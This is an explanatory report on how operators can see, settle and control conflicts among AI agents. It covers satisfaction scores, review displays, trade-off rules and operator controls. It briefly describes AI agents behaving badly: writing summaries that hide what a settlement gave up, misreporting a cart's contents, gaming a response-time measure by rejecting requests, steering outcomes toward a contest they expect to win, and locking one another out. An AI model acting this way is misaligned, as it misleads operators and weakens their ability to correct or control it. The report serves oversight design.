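Zhou reports no user study and lists one as future work. The paper therefore shows how such a display could work, but gives no evidence that people notice more conflicts with it or settle them better.

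### A score that can hide a failure

For each goal, the verifier reports a pass-or-fail flag and a satisfaction score. The score combines hard conditions, which the plan must meet, with soft conditions, which are preferences:

$$S = \frac{\text{hard conditions met}}{\text{all hard conditions}} + \lambda \times \frac{\text{soft conditions met}}{\text{all soft conditions}}$$

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the preferences count. Zhou gives no value for it, so suppose λ = 0.5 and the cloud company is comparing two plans against four hard conditions. Plan A meets every preference but only three of the hard conditions, because it deletes logs that the company must keep. Plan B meets all four hard conditions but none of the preferences.

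$$S_A = \tfrac{3}{4} + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.25 \qquad\qquad S_B = \tfrac{4}{4} + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.0$$

Plan A scores higher than the alternative, 1.25 to 1, even though it breaks a requirement. An operator who looked only at the scores would choose it.

Lowering λ only partly solves the problem. With $n$ hard conditions, a plan that misses one of them and meets every preference scores $1 - 1/n + \lambda$. This is higher than the score of 1 for a plan like B whenever $\lambda > 1/n$. At λ = 0.5, the problem arises whenever a goal has three or more hard conditions. A company could set λ below $1/n$, but with 20 hard conditions λ would have to be below 0.05, and the preferences would then hardly affect the score.

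The score also treats all hard conditions as equal. A plan that misses a delivery date by an hour loses as much as one that exposes customer data. For both reasons, operators need to see the pass-or-fail flag beside the score, assuming a goal passes only when it meets every hard condition. A safer display would list passing plans first, use the score only to rank plans within each group, and name the condition that a failing plan breaks.

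### What helps people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of what people notice when they check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser while the screen shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

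The researchers first watched people use this display unmodified. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding runs that failed technically or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Many participants complained that the text was long and repetitive.

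The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text whose phrases linked to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others.

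These percentages are rough because each display was tested with a different set of three tasks, and some tasks may have been harder. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the process, but a sensible process can still include a wrong price.

In the last study, the researchers built the specification into the original display and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. In the table below, Hedges' g is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

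| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster with the new display, but the interval for the time saved includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Of the effects they report, only the rise in confidence among people who had missed an error has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

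According to counts calculated from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were slightly more accurate with the new display because they accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

The researchers suspect the green check marks contributed to this confidence. They also point out that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so people at work might catch fewer errors with either display.

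The list of assumptions was probably the most promising element. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. With the original display, only two people noticed this, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. When the researchers listed such assumptions, participants praised the list and two used it to find errors. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had looked for but not found.

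The studies involved a single agent and questions with a right answer, whereas a conflict between objectives often has none. Still, a settlement between agents consists largely of assumptions, which are choices the agents made without asking. The operator of the cloud service would learn more from "Assumed that logs older than 30 days have no value" than from a diagram of how the agents reached agreement. To test whether its own display works, a company can plant a few known conflicts and count how many its operators find, since asking them how confident they feel would not show this.

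### How far to trust an agent's summary

Most displays of this kind depend on what the agents report about themselves. One participant in the pizza task added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant had no reason to doubt the log and believed it. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

A better layout does not correct such a mistake. In the last study, the researchers prepared the requirements and check marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. A company that automated the display would need another program to write the summaries, which could add errors of its own. OrchVis has a similar weakness because it uses a language model to turn text and images into data for the verifier.

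Conflict gives an agent a further reason to write a misleading summary, because it may have won the dispute it is describing, as the Rust agent won its tournament. In the cloud service, the cost agent might report that "all agents agreed on a shorter storage period". This would be true, but an operator reading it would not learn that the security agent had objected or why it gave in.

When an agent summarizes its work, an operator can check what it says changed against the system itself, by opening the cart or reading the storage setting, and should do so when the change is important. The agent's account of why it acted is harder to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research that found AI models' explanations may not match the process that produced their answers. The agent's stated reasons are therefore useful clues, but an operator can't rely on them alone to judge whether the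 action was justified.

The agent that gained from a settlement is the worst source on what the settlement gave up. The operator can also ask the agent that conceded and compare the two accounts. Any disagreement shows the operator where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly when the agents are copies of one model, because Anthropic found that such copies tend to act alike. The principal who lost something may be the only one who knows how much it was worth.

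*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, recommends making it easier for users to connect a final output to the agent work behind it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked such links, but some also accepted wrong answers because they could see evidence, without checking whether it supported the conclusion. Links are most useful when they lead to something the agent didn't write, such as the setting itself or the web page the agent claims to have read.

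### Watching the agents together

All of these displays help a person judge what an agent or a plan has achieved. In *Coordination Transparency* (2026), Bohr argues that this is the wrong thing to judge when the important outcomes arise from coordination among machines. People then apply tools designed for human decisions to a process that no single decision-maker controls. The result is a "governance illusion", in which operators appear to be in control through the interface, but no one can effectively control how the agents coordinate.

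Bohr proposes overseeing the interactions directly instead, through interaction logging, live monitoring of coordination, intervention hooks and boundary conditions. In the cloud service, the company would record what the agents tell one another and watch those messages for patterns as the agents work. It would also need points at which a person can step in, and limits on what the agents may arrange among themselves.

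The cloud service offers some support for the argument. An operator who reviewed only one agent's record of the nightly dispute over the number of servers would see a series of sensible decisions, whether savings by the cost agent or precautions by the reliability agent. The operator would have to compare the two records to see the waste. Comparing records is also necessary to catch an author and a reviewer who approve each other's work too easily, because any one approval may be correct.

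People can't absorb every interaction. The number of pairs among $n$ agents is $n(n-1)/2$, so the three agents in the cloud service form 3 pairs, while the 80 agents in Anthropic's largest game-building groups formed 3,160. In interviews, Naik and colleagues found that details useful to a developer may overwhelm other users, while a summary that suits those users may leave out what an auditor needs. The 13 interviewees, all at one company, described what they wanted, and the researchers didn't test whether any display helped.

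This reply rules out asking an operator to read the agents' messages, but Bohr's proposal doesn't have to mean that. A program can count how often two agents reverse each other's changes and alert the operator when the count passes a limit. The operator then reads one exchange instead of thousands. Developers and auditors can still consult the full record. Each group sees the part it needs, in line with Data & Society's advice that transparency should be selective and fit the task and the user.

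One of the builders interviewed by Naik and colleagues suggested a group chat display for agents that converse and a diagram with arrows for agents that follow a business process. An operator may need both when agents conflict. The diagram can show that log storage affects intrusion detection, and the chat can show how the security agent came to concede.

The drawback of selection is that somebody must decide in advance which patterns deserve an alert. Repeated reversals, as in the server dispute, are easy to count, but the tournament would be much harder to catch. A monitor that counted reversals would have shown the situation improving as the agents moved from sabotage to an agreed contest, even though two of the three users were losing what they had asked for. Catching that case would require an alert for the concession itself, such as a notice to a principal whenever an agent abandons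 an instruction.

Recording also has to start before there is a problem. One of the builders told Naik and colleagues that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the messages that would explain a settlement may be gone, like the log entries in the cloud service.

When an agent belongs to another company, the operator may be able to observe little beyond its interactions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that an organisation has limited visibility of the design and internal state of other organisations' agents, and that better visibility depends on voluntary cooperation or a shared agreement. The company in the cloud example could log every message between its own agents and a supplier's, but it would probably need a contract that required the supplier to disclose what it had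 instructed its agent to achieve.

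## How can an organisation decide a trade-off between objectives?

An operator who can see a conflict still needs a trade-off rule to settle it. Suppose the agents in the cloud service find three ways to run it:

| Option | Cost per day | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 180 ms |
| B | $700 | 230 ms |
| C | $500 | 400 ms |

Response time is how many milliseconds a customer waits for an answer. All three options are on the Pareto frontier, because each faster one costs more. If an agent proposed a fourth option at $800 and 250 ms, the operator could reject it without any rule, since B is cheaper and faster. To choose between A, B and C, people have to judge how much speed is worth, and they can express that judgement in four ways.

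| Rule | What people have to supply | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | A ranking of the objectives | A if speed comes first, C if cost does |
| Minimum thresholds | Acceptable limits, and an objective to improve within them | B, for a ceiling of 250 ms at the lowest cost |
| Weighted sum | An exchange rate between the objectives | A, B or C, depending on the rate |
| Human choice from the Pareto frontier | A person with the time and authority to compare the options | Whichever option that person prefers |

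### Priorities and thresholds

Under strict priority, the company compares options on its most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. People only have to rank the objectives, but the rule can force extreme choices. If speed comes first, the company would have to choose an option with a response time of 179 ms over option A, even if the faster option cost $5,000 a day. Option B can't win under either ranking, although many managers would probably choose it.

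Strict priority works better when the highest-ranked objectives are rules that an option either meets or breaks. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, ranks the system's hard rules first, the client's hard rules second and the client's soft rules last. Many options may meet all the hard rules, and the soft rules can then help decide between them.

A threshold is a limit that every acceptable option must meet. A ceiling of 250 ms rules out C, and B is the cheaper of the two remaining options. Managers may find a limit easier to state than an exchange rate, and a customer contract may already set one. Managers also have to name the objective that the agents should improve within the limits, in this case cost.

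Thresholds give odd results near the limit. If the company lowered its ceiling from 230 ms to 229 ms, it would have to switch from B to A and pay $300 a day more for a difference no customer would notice. Beating the limit also counts for nothing, so an option with a response time of 100 ms would lose to B if it cost one dollar more. If the ceiling were 170 ms, no option would qualify, so whoever sets the thresholds has to decide in advance what the agents should do in that case, such as keep the current setup and ask the operator.

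### Weighted sums

A weighted sum converts the objectives into a single total. Let $w$ be the amount, in dollars a day, that the company would pay to make the service one millisecond faster. The agents then choose the option with the lowest total:

$$\text{total} = \text{cost} + w \times \text{response time}$$

| $w$ | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,180 | 930 | 900 | C |
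| 2 | 1,360 | 1,160 | 1,300 | B |
| 8 | 2,440 | 2,540 | 3,700 | A |

The choice changes at the value of $w$ where two options have the same total. For B and C, this happens when $700 + 230w = 500 + 400w$, so $w = 200/170$, or about 1.18. For A and B, it happens when $1{,}000 + 180w = 700 + 230w$, so $w = 6$. The company therefore doesn't need a precise figure. If its managers agree that a millisecond is worth between $2 and $5 a day, they should choose B.

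Doubling $w$ from 1 to 2 changes the choice, but doubling it again to 4 does not. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warn that outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights. They also criticise the common practice of adjusting weights until a system behaves acceptably, because the result can be much worse than the best available. In one of their examples, engineers designed a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results by combining the two aims into a single score. A later study tried several ways of combining them and found some better controllers.

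The result depends on the units as well as the weights. Suppose a manager says that cost and speed are equally important, and the agents measure cost in thousands of dollars. With equal weights, C has the lowest total if they measure response time in seconds, but A has the lowest if they measure it in tenths of a second. The manager's statement is too vague to use as a rule until somebody converts it into a price per millisecond.

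A weighted sum can also make a reasonable option impossible to choose. Suppose the agents find an option D that costs $650 and takes 330 ms. It is on the Pareto frontier, because it is cheaper than B and faster than C. But D has a lower total than B only if $w$ is below 0.5, and a lower total than C only if $w$ is above about 2.14, so no weight selects it. Choosing the lowest-cost option that takes at most 350 ms would select D. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, found the same problem in a simulated hospital emergency department, where managers could shorten waiting times by opening a minor injuries unit for more hours a week. No fixed weight would select four of the 11 combinations of waiting time and opening hours on the frontier.

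### Choosing from the frontier

A person can instead look at the options on the frontier and pick one. This requires no formula, and the person can consider things nobody has measured. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences. A manager who can't put a price on a millisecond may still know at once that saving $200 a day isn't worth making every customer wait 400 ms.

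The choice also puts limits on the manager's exchange rate. A roughly consistent manager who prefers B to both A and C values each millisecond saved at between $1.18 and $6 a day. The operator could narrow this range by asking about another pair, such as B and a new option at $850 and 190 ms. The new option costs $150 more and saves 40 ms, so a manager who prefers it values each millisecond saved at more than $3.75 a day.

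This method takes more of people's time than any other, and it becomes harder as objectives multiply. Hayes and colleagues cite a study of military purchasing that lists about seventeen objectives for a single tank. Few people could compare hundreds of options on so many measures, so somebody has to shorten the list of options. If an agent shortens it, the agent can influence the result by leaving options out, much as the Rust agent in Anthropic's experiment proposed a contest it expected to win. There is also little evidence on how well AI agents can find the frontier. *LLM Agents for Combinatorial Efficient Frontiers* (2026) notes that decision-makers often need to see it, but that researchers have done limited work on using such agents for problems with several objectives.

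### Why the agents can't work out the weight

The exchange rate $w$ between speed and money has to come from someone who cares about both, because neither the cost agent nor the reliability agent can derive it from its own objective. The cost agent's objective does not include speed, which amounts to setting $w = 0$ and leads to C. The reliability agent would choose A whatever it costs, because its objective does not include money.

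The agents can supply evidence for choosing $w$. Suppose the reliability agent studies past sales and estimates that each extra millisecond loses the company $3 of profit a day. A company that cares only about current profit could then set $w$ at 3. Without disputing the estimate, a company trying to win customers from a faster rival might set it at 7 and accept a loss for a while, and one that is short of cash might set it at 1. How much weight to put on growth or on cash is a business judgement that the people responsible for the business have to make.

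Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't decide the trade-off either, at least when the decision is important. An engineer who sets the weights has to guess both what the decision-makers want and how the system will respond. The same applies to the cloud service's operator, who may know better than anyone how to run the servers but has no special knowledge of what finance would pay for speed.

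Bargaining between the agents doesn't solve the problem, because the compromise may not be the trade-off the user wants. Hayes and colleagues raise this objection to methods that treat each objective as an agent and let the agents vote or negotiate. For example, the cost and reliability agents might agree on the midpoint between 180 and 400 ms, but there is no reason to think the midpoint is best for the company. The objection is weaker when the agents represent parties with separate interests, since voting and bargaining were meant for such cases.

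An organisation could also have AI agents play the people concerned and weight the objectives. Boresta and colleagues tested this for a clinic's appointment schedule. Three agents, all running the same small language model, played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. At first, the ratings made sense. All three agents rated overtime higher when the researchers described a clinic that was running late. Under all four conditions tested, each agent also gave more relative weight to its own role's concern than the other two agents did.

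The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. Afterwards, the difference between roles remained clear in only 3 of the 12 comparisons and had clearly reversed in 6. When the agents also exchanged arguments, it remained clear in 1 and reversed in 3. A formula that moved all the ratings toward their average preserved the difference in all 12, but it was bound to, because it kept the ratings in the same order. A company that let its agents discuss the weights could therefore lose the differences between departments that it wanted them to represent.

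For the emergency department, Boresta and colleagues asked agents to choose between pairs of options and tried to infer weights from the answers. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Knowing the options' waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of the agents' choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. The researchers didn't compare the agents' answers with those of real patients or staff. Larger models might be more consistent, but a hospital would still need that comparison before it could treat even perfectly consistent answers as its own preferences.

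### An early precedent

Engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents based on language models, in autonomic computing, the effort to build computer systems that manage themselves according to goals set by an administrator. Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, used two existing IBM products to run a web application. One product, the performance manager, controlled how many requests each server handled at once, and the other, the power manager, limited a server's electricity use by slowing its processor.

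The two managers interfered with each other even when the number of users and the power limit stayed constant. The performance manager calculated as if the processor were running at full speed. When the power manager slowed the processor down, the performance manager overestimated the computing each request needed and admitted fewer requests. Power use fell, so the power manager sped the processor up again, and the cycle repeated. The researchers stopped the cycle by giving the performance manager the processor's actual speed.

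That ended the oscillation but didn't determine how much speed to give up for lower power use. For this, the researchers used a formula that combined a threshold with a weighted sum:

$$U = 1 - \max\left(0,\ \frac{RT}{1000} - 1\right) - \varepsilon \times \text{power}$$

Here $RT$ is the average response time in milliseconds, power is in watts, and a higher $U$ is better. Responding faster than the target of 1,000 ms does not raise $U$. The administrator sets ε (epsilon), the value of saving a watt. At ε = 0.01, saving a watt is worth 10 ms of delay beyond the target, and at ε = 0.05 it is worth 50 ms.

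The researchers then worked out the best power limit for each level of demand. They derived one policy by hand from about a week of measurements and two others by machine learning from about 12 hours of data. They ran each policy for roughly 10 hours.

| Policy | ε | Average power | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power management | – | 104.9 W | – |
| Designed by hand | 0.01 | 95.3 W | 9.2% |
| Machine learning | 0.01 | 96.1 W | 8.4% |
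| Machine learning | 0.05 | 92.7 W | 11.6% |

Much of the power saving came from slowing responses where the formula gave no value to extra speed. At one point, the unmanaged server used about 109 watts to respond in 350 ms, while the hand-designed policy used 97 watts to respond in 900 ms, which was still within the target. At ε = 0.05, response times were also about 20 to 30% worse, in return for further savings. The machine-learning method was the same at both values of ε, so the difference between the two results reflects the administrator's choice of ε.

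These detailed results come from a single server with one type of request, so they are weak evidence of how much a modern data centre would save. The division of work is a more useful precedent, because an administrator chose the trade-off and the software worked out how to achieve it. The administrator could also set the value of performance by entering a target time and choosing one of seven levels of importance, from very low to very high. This is easier than choosing a number, but an administrator who picks "high" may not realise how much power that will use.

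The IBM researchers built on this work in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers* (Das, Kephart and colleagues, 2008), which demonstrated a prototype for managing power across a data centre. IBM Research (2009) presented a design in which a coordinator held the joint formula, asked the power and performance agents to predict the effects of using different numbers of servers, and chose the best number. A managing agent could apply a company's rule similarly. But *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* (Kansal, Liu and colleagues, 2009) points out that engineers often can't design such controls jointly, because they can't see inside all the parts. A company that buys agents from several suppliers may have the same difficulty.

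### From plain language to a rule

People usually give AI agents their goals in words. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), which considers the people who run data centres, networks and power supplies for AI, gives the example of an instruction to reduce the carbon footprint of a group of computers used to train AI models. The instruction does not specify which jobs to move, which sites may receive them, which constraints take precedence, or how much worse other results may become. An agent could satisfy it by delaying a few jobs overnight or all of them for a month.

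Cruzes proposes that a language model should help fill these gaps but should never control the equipment directly:

1. The language model turns the operator's goal into structured objectives and constraints.
2. Separate agents for computing, power, cooling and network routes propose actions. Each lists the constraints its proposal satisfies and the trade-offs it involves.
3. A coordination layer checks whether the proposals can satisfy every constraint together.
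4. A digital twin, which is a simulation kept up to date with the real system, tests the combined action.
5. Only an action that passes this test can go ahead.

Legal and safety limits are thresholds in this design, so an agent can't exceed one to improve performance. If no combination of proposals meets all the limits, the system keeps its current configuration, reports which constraints conflict, and waits for the operator. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Cruzes lets the system move some jobs to the least constrained site, relax a constraint, and log this for later review. A person might then learn of the trade-off only after the system had made it. A company adopting the design would need to specify which limits, if any, the system may relax.

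The paper describes an architecture but reports no test of it. The architecture's checks should catch an action that breaks a stated limit, but they can't show that the language model translated the goal correctly. Suppose the operator of the cloud service writes "keep the service fast without wasting money", and the model turns this into a weighted sum with $w = 2$. Option B would pass every check, even though nobody at the company chose that weight. The people who set the goal should therefore approve the structured version before the agents use it, preferably along with a statement of its consequences, such as "This rule selects B, and would select A if a millisecond were worth more than $6 a day."

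*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) is more optimistic about plain language. It argues that words capture what people want more directly than numbers, and that a language model can turn a description into code that rewards the right behaviour. One of its examples is that robots should "work together efficiently without collisions". This description conveys more than a score, and a model may include concerns that an engineer would forget. But it doesn't specify how slowly the robots may move to avoid a collision. If the person doesn't decide this, the model will have to when it writes the code.

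### Objections to weights and scores

Hayes and colleagues note that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical concerns with economic results in one score. The head of security, for example, might refuse to state how many dollars of savings would justify exposing one customer's data. A company can respect this objection by setting a threshold for such values or giving them strict priority. It still can't avoid the trade-off entirely, because any limited security budget leaves some risk that more spending would reduce. But accepting a small risk that remains after reasonable precautions is different from letting an agent sell customers' privacy whenever the price is high enough.

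A single score also makes decisions harder to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that breaks a vase. With one combined score, it could only report that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451. If it tracked its objectives separately, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the estimated risk or how much weight the robot gave it. Even a company that uses a weighted sum should keep a separate figure for each objective.

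Agents may also find ways to improve a measure without improving what it stands for. The reliability agent could reduce the average response time by rejecting slow requests, since an error message takes only a few milliseconds to send. The weighted sum would then improve while customers got no answer. A limit on rejected requests would close this loophole, although an agent might find another. It also helps if the agent doesn't do the measuring itself. In *LiveMACE*, a conventional program checks whether each trading decision obeyed the rules, while a language model separately grades how well the agent reasoned about them. The grader sees the program's result but is instructed not to copy it into its own score. The evaluation also covers decisions not to trade, so an agent can't avoid assessment by doing nothing. Having a person decide instead of a formula wouldn't remove the problem, because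 the person would still compare options by their reported response times.

Weights can also become outdated. Hayes and colleagues point out that preferences change, for example when a new government takes over a purchasing plan. If the company has kept the full set of options, its managers can pick another without starting again. It also helps to set a review date and to know how far a weight can move before the choice changes. At $w = 3$, the company has no reason to switch from B until its valuation of speed doubles.

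However, a rule can stay useful for longer than a fixed setting. If the price of option A fell to $800, the same weight of 3 would select A, with a total of 1,340 against 1,390 for B. An instruction to "use option B" would still select B. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a more serious case. In a six-month record of two groups of trading agents, a slider fixed how much the agents could borrow to enlarge their trades, while market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. The same setting was therefore much riskier at some times than at others. The paper recommends adjusting the borrowing to the volatility automatically, so that people could set the risk they are willing to take and leave the calculation to the software.

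The objection that averages hide who loses is perhaps the most serious for oversight. Option B's average of 230 ms could mean 150 ms for nine-tenths of the customers and 950 ms for the rest. It would still meet the 250 ms ceiling, and the weighted sum would treat it the same as a service that took 230 ms for everyone. Averages over time can also mislead. Cruzes notes that a data centre with an acceptable annual average for the carbon intensity of its electricity may have exceeded the limit during thousands of shorter periods.

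An average matters when good results can make up for bad ones. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, but a commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival can't. The people who set a rule have to say which case theirs resembles. If every customer needs tolerable service, the company can set a separate ceiling for each region or customer group.

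A company can account only for groups that somebody has thought of. Hayes and colleagues describe an imaginary traffic system whose designers treat pollution as one citywide objective. The designers find high pollution around a school only when they inspect a map of the results, and they then add a separate objective for such places. The original objectives did not consider the schoolchildren separately, and adjusting the weights would not have revealed the omission. Before adopting a rule, a company should therefore check how the rule's results differ between groups, as well as the totals.

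### When to fix the rule in advance

Boresta and colleagues distinguish methods in which people state their preferences before, during or after the search for solutions. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) explains why asking first may fail. Sometimes people don't yet know how much each outcome will be worth to them, and sometimes they can choose between actual options but can never express their preferences as a formula.

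A rule set in advance suits decisions that recur often, have familiar consequences and are easy to reverse, such as how many servers the cloud service runs. The agents may change that number many times a night, a mistake wastes a few dollars or slows the service for a few minutes, and the company can learn from the results. Cruzes estimates that a system with hundreds of sites may make millions of such decisions a day. No manager could approve every one, so without a rule the agents will make them on their own.

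Case-by-case decisions suit conflicts that are rare, hard to measure or irreversible, such as the one over how long to keep security logs. The company may have no record of an intrusion that old logs would have revealed, so any weight it assigned would be largely guesswork. It also can't recover the logs once the agents delete them. The heads of finance and security can compare specific options, such as keeping logs for one, six or twelve months, and record why they chose one.

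An organisation can also use the two approaches in sequence. The managers might first choose from the frontier whenever speed and cost conflict. If they keep choosing options that imply a value of $2 to $5 per millisecond, the company can turn that range into a rule. The operator can check that the managers' choices are stable by presenting some pairs of options in both orders, as Boresta and colleagues did with their agents. The agents could then act alone whenever every value in the range selects the same option, and ask the managers otherwise. With the three original options, the agents would never need to ask. If the price of A fell to $800, the choice between A and B would switch at $w = 2$, the bottom of the range. A slightly smaller fall would put the switch inside the range, and the agents would have to ask the managers.

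## What must operators be able to stop or change, and who should have that authority?

A trade-off rule has little effect if the agents can ignore it, or if nobody can step in when it gives a bad result. Operators therefore also need controls over what the agents can do.

| When it acts | Control | Conflict it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work | Separate identities | None directly, but other controls depend on them | Administration |
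| Before work | Narrow access | Direct and hidden | Somebody else has to do what the agent can't |
| Before work | One owner per resource | Direct | Other agents have to ask and wait |
| Before work | Lease or lock | Direct | Other agents wait, even in an emergency |
| Before work | Spending limit | Direct, and disputes over a shared budget | It may block a justified expense |
| During work | Pausing one branch | Direct and indirect | The paused work falls behind |
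| During work | Changing a priority | Direct and indirect | Another objective suffers |
| During work | Withdrawing access | Any kind | Useful work stops too |
| Afterwards | Undoing changes | Any kind, if the change is reversible | It may erase other agents' later work |
| Afterwards | Repairing harm | Any kind | Money and staff time |

The nightly dispute over how many servers the cloud service should run shows how the controls work together. If each server costs $50 a day, option A from the earlier example uses 20 servers, option B 14 and option C 10. The reliability agent keeps raising the number toward 20, and the cost agent keeps lowering it toward 10.

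### Before work starts

If two agents share an account, the operator can't tell their changes apart or block one without blocking the other. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a unique, verifiable identity for every agent, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also recommends a central register of identities and permissions, so that the company can find and remove any it no longer needs.

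Narrow access means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The cost agent has to read the bills, but it may not need the power to shut down servers that customers are using. If it could shut down only test servers and had to recommend any other cuts, the nightly cycle would end. Narrow access also reduces hidden conflict, because an agent that can change fewer settings has fewer ways to cause damage nobody foresaw. But it leaves more of the work to people. IMDA describes an agent that handles internal IT requests at Dayos, an automation company. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

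A company can also let only one agent change a resource and have the others send it requests. If the reliability agent owned the server count, the cycle would end, but the count would probably settle at 20. A better owner might be a simple program that receives both agents' forecasts and applies the company's trade-off rule. Single ownership does little to prevent indirect conflict, because actions such as the security agent's restarts don't change the server count.

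Sometimes control has to move between agents. The cost agent may want to run the service on 12 servers for half an hour to measure the response time, which it can't do if the reliability agent keeps adding more. A lock would give the cost agent exclusive use of the server count until it released the lock, but if the agent crashed first, the others could wait forever. A lease avoids this by expiring at a set time:

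1. The cost agent requests control of the server count. A lease program grants it 30 minutes and issues a number, say 41.
2. The server controller accepts only commands that carry the current number, so it rejects the reliability agent's requests.
3. The lease expires, and the reliability agent takes the next one, number 42.
4. A delayed command from the cost agent arrives with number 41. The controller rejects it because the current number is now 42.

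Without the numbers, the delayed command could shut down servers after the cost agent had lost the right to do so.

Long leases are risky. If a crowd of customers arrives one minute into the cost agent's 30-minute lease, the service could be slow for the remaining 29 minutes unless the company lets the reliability agent break the lease in an emergency. Leases also don't settle the disagreement, because two agents that take turns will still undo each other's work, only more slowly. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a limited time or a single session, but these aren't necessarily exclusive, so two agents could hold them at once.

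A spending limit restricts what an agent can do in a dispute. With a ceiling of $800 a day, the reliability agent can run at most 16 servers all day. The cost agent needs a minimum instead, say 12 servers, because it does harm by cutting too many. The two agents can still disagree, but only about how many servers to run between 12 and 16.

Both limits have to apply to the total. If the company limited the cost agent to removing one server per command, the agent could still remove ten with ten commands. If the security agent could also start servers and had its own $800 ceiling, the two agents together could spend $1,600. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks any action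 outside the agent's authority. Too small a margin would delay legitimate payments, just as the $800 ceiling could prevent the reliability agent from responding to a surge.

### During work

Suppose the company has set the floor and the ceiling but still lets both agents change the server count. The operator gets an alert that the count has changed nine times in an hour. Pausing only the cost agent would end the cycle, but the reliability agent could then go straight to 16 servers. The operator can instead stop both agents from changing the server count and fix it at 14, while the cost agent keeps checking bills and the reliability agent keeps redirecting traffic. But the service can't add servers for a surge until the operator lifts the freeze.

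Pausing work also limits an indirect conflict if the operator knows which tasks affect the same outcome. The operator could postpone the security agent's restarts until morning to keep the service fast, but the servers would then go without their updates for several more hours.

Changing a priority lets the work continue. If a sale starts at eight, the operator might raise the value of a millisecond from $3 a day to $7 until noon, and the weighted sum would then select option A instead of B. But A needs 20 servers and the ceiling allows only 16, so somebody also has to raise the ceiling. The operator should change the priority in the program that applies the rule, because a message to one agent would leave the other following the old priority. The new priority should also expire automatically, or the company could still be paying for option A weeks after the sale.

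If an agent keeps acting despite a pause, the operator can cancel the credentials it uses to log in. This works even when the conflict is hidden, because the operator can cut an agent off without understanding how it is causing harm. It fails if the agent has another way in, such as a shared password. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment locked one another out, so a company should also make sure that no agent can remove the operator's access. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* advises companies to test how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority. Such a test could also reveal forgotten credentials.

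### Why a stop message may not stop an agent

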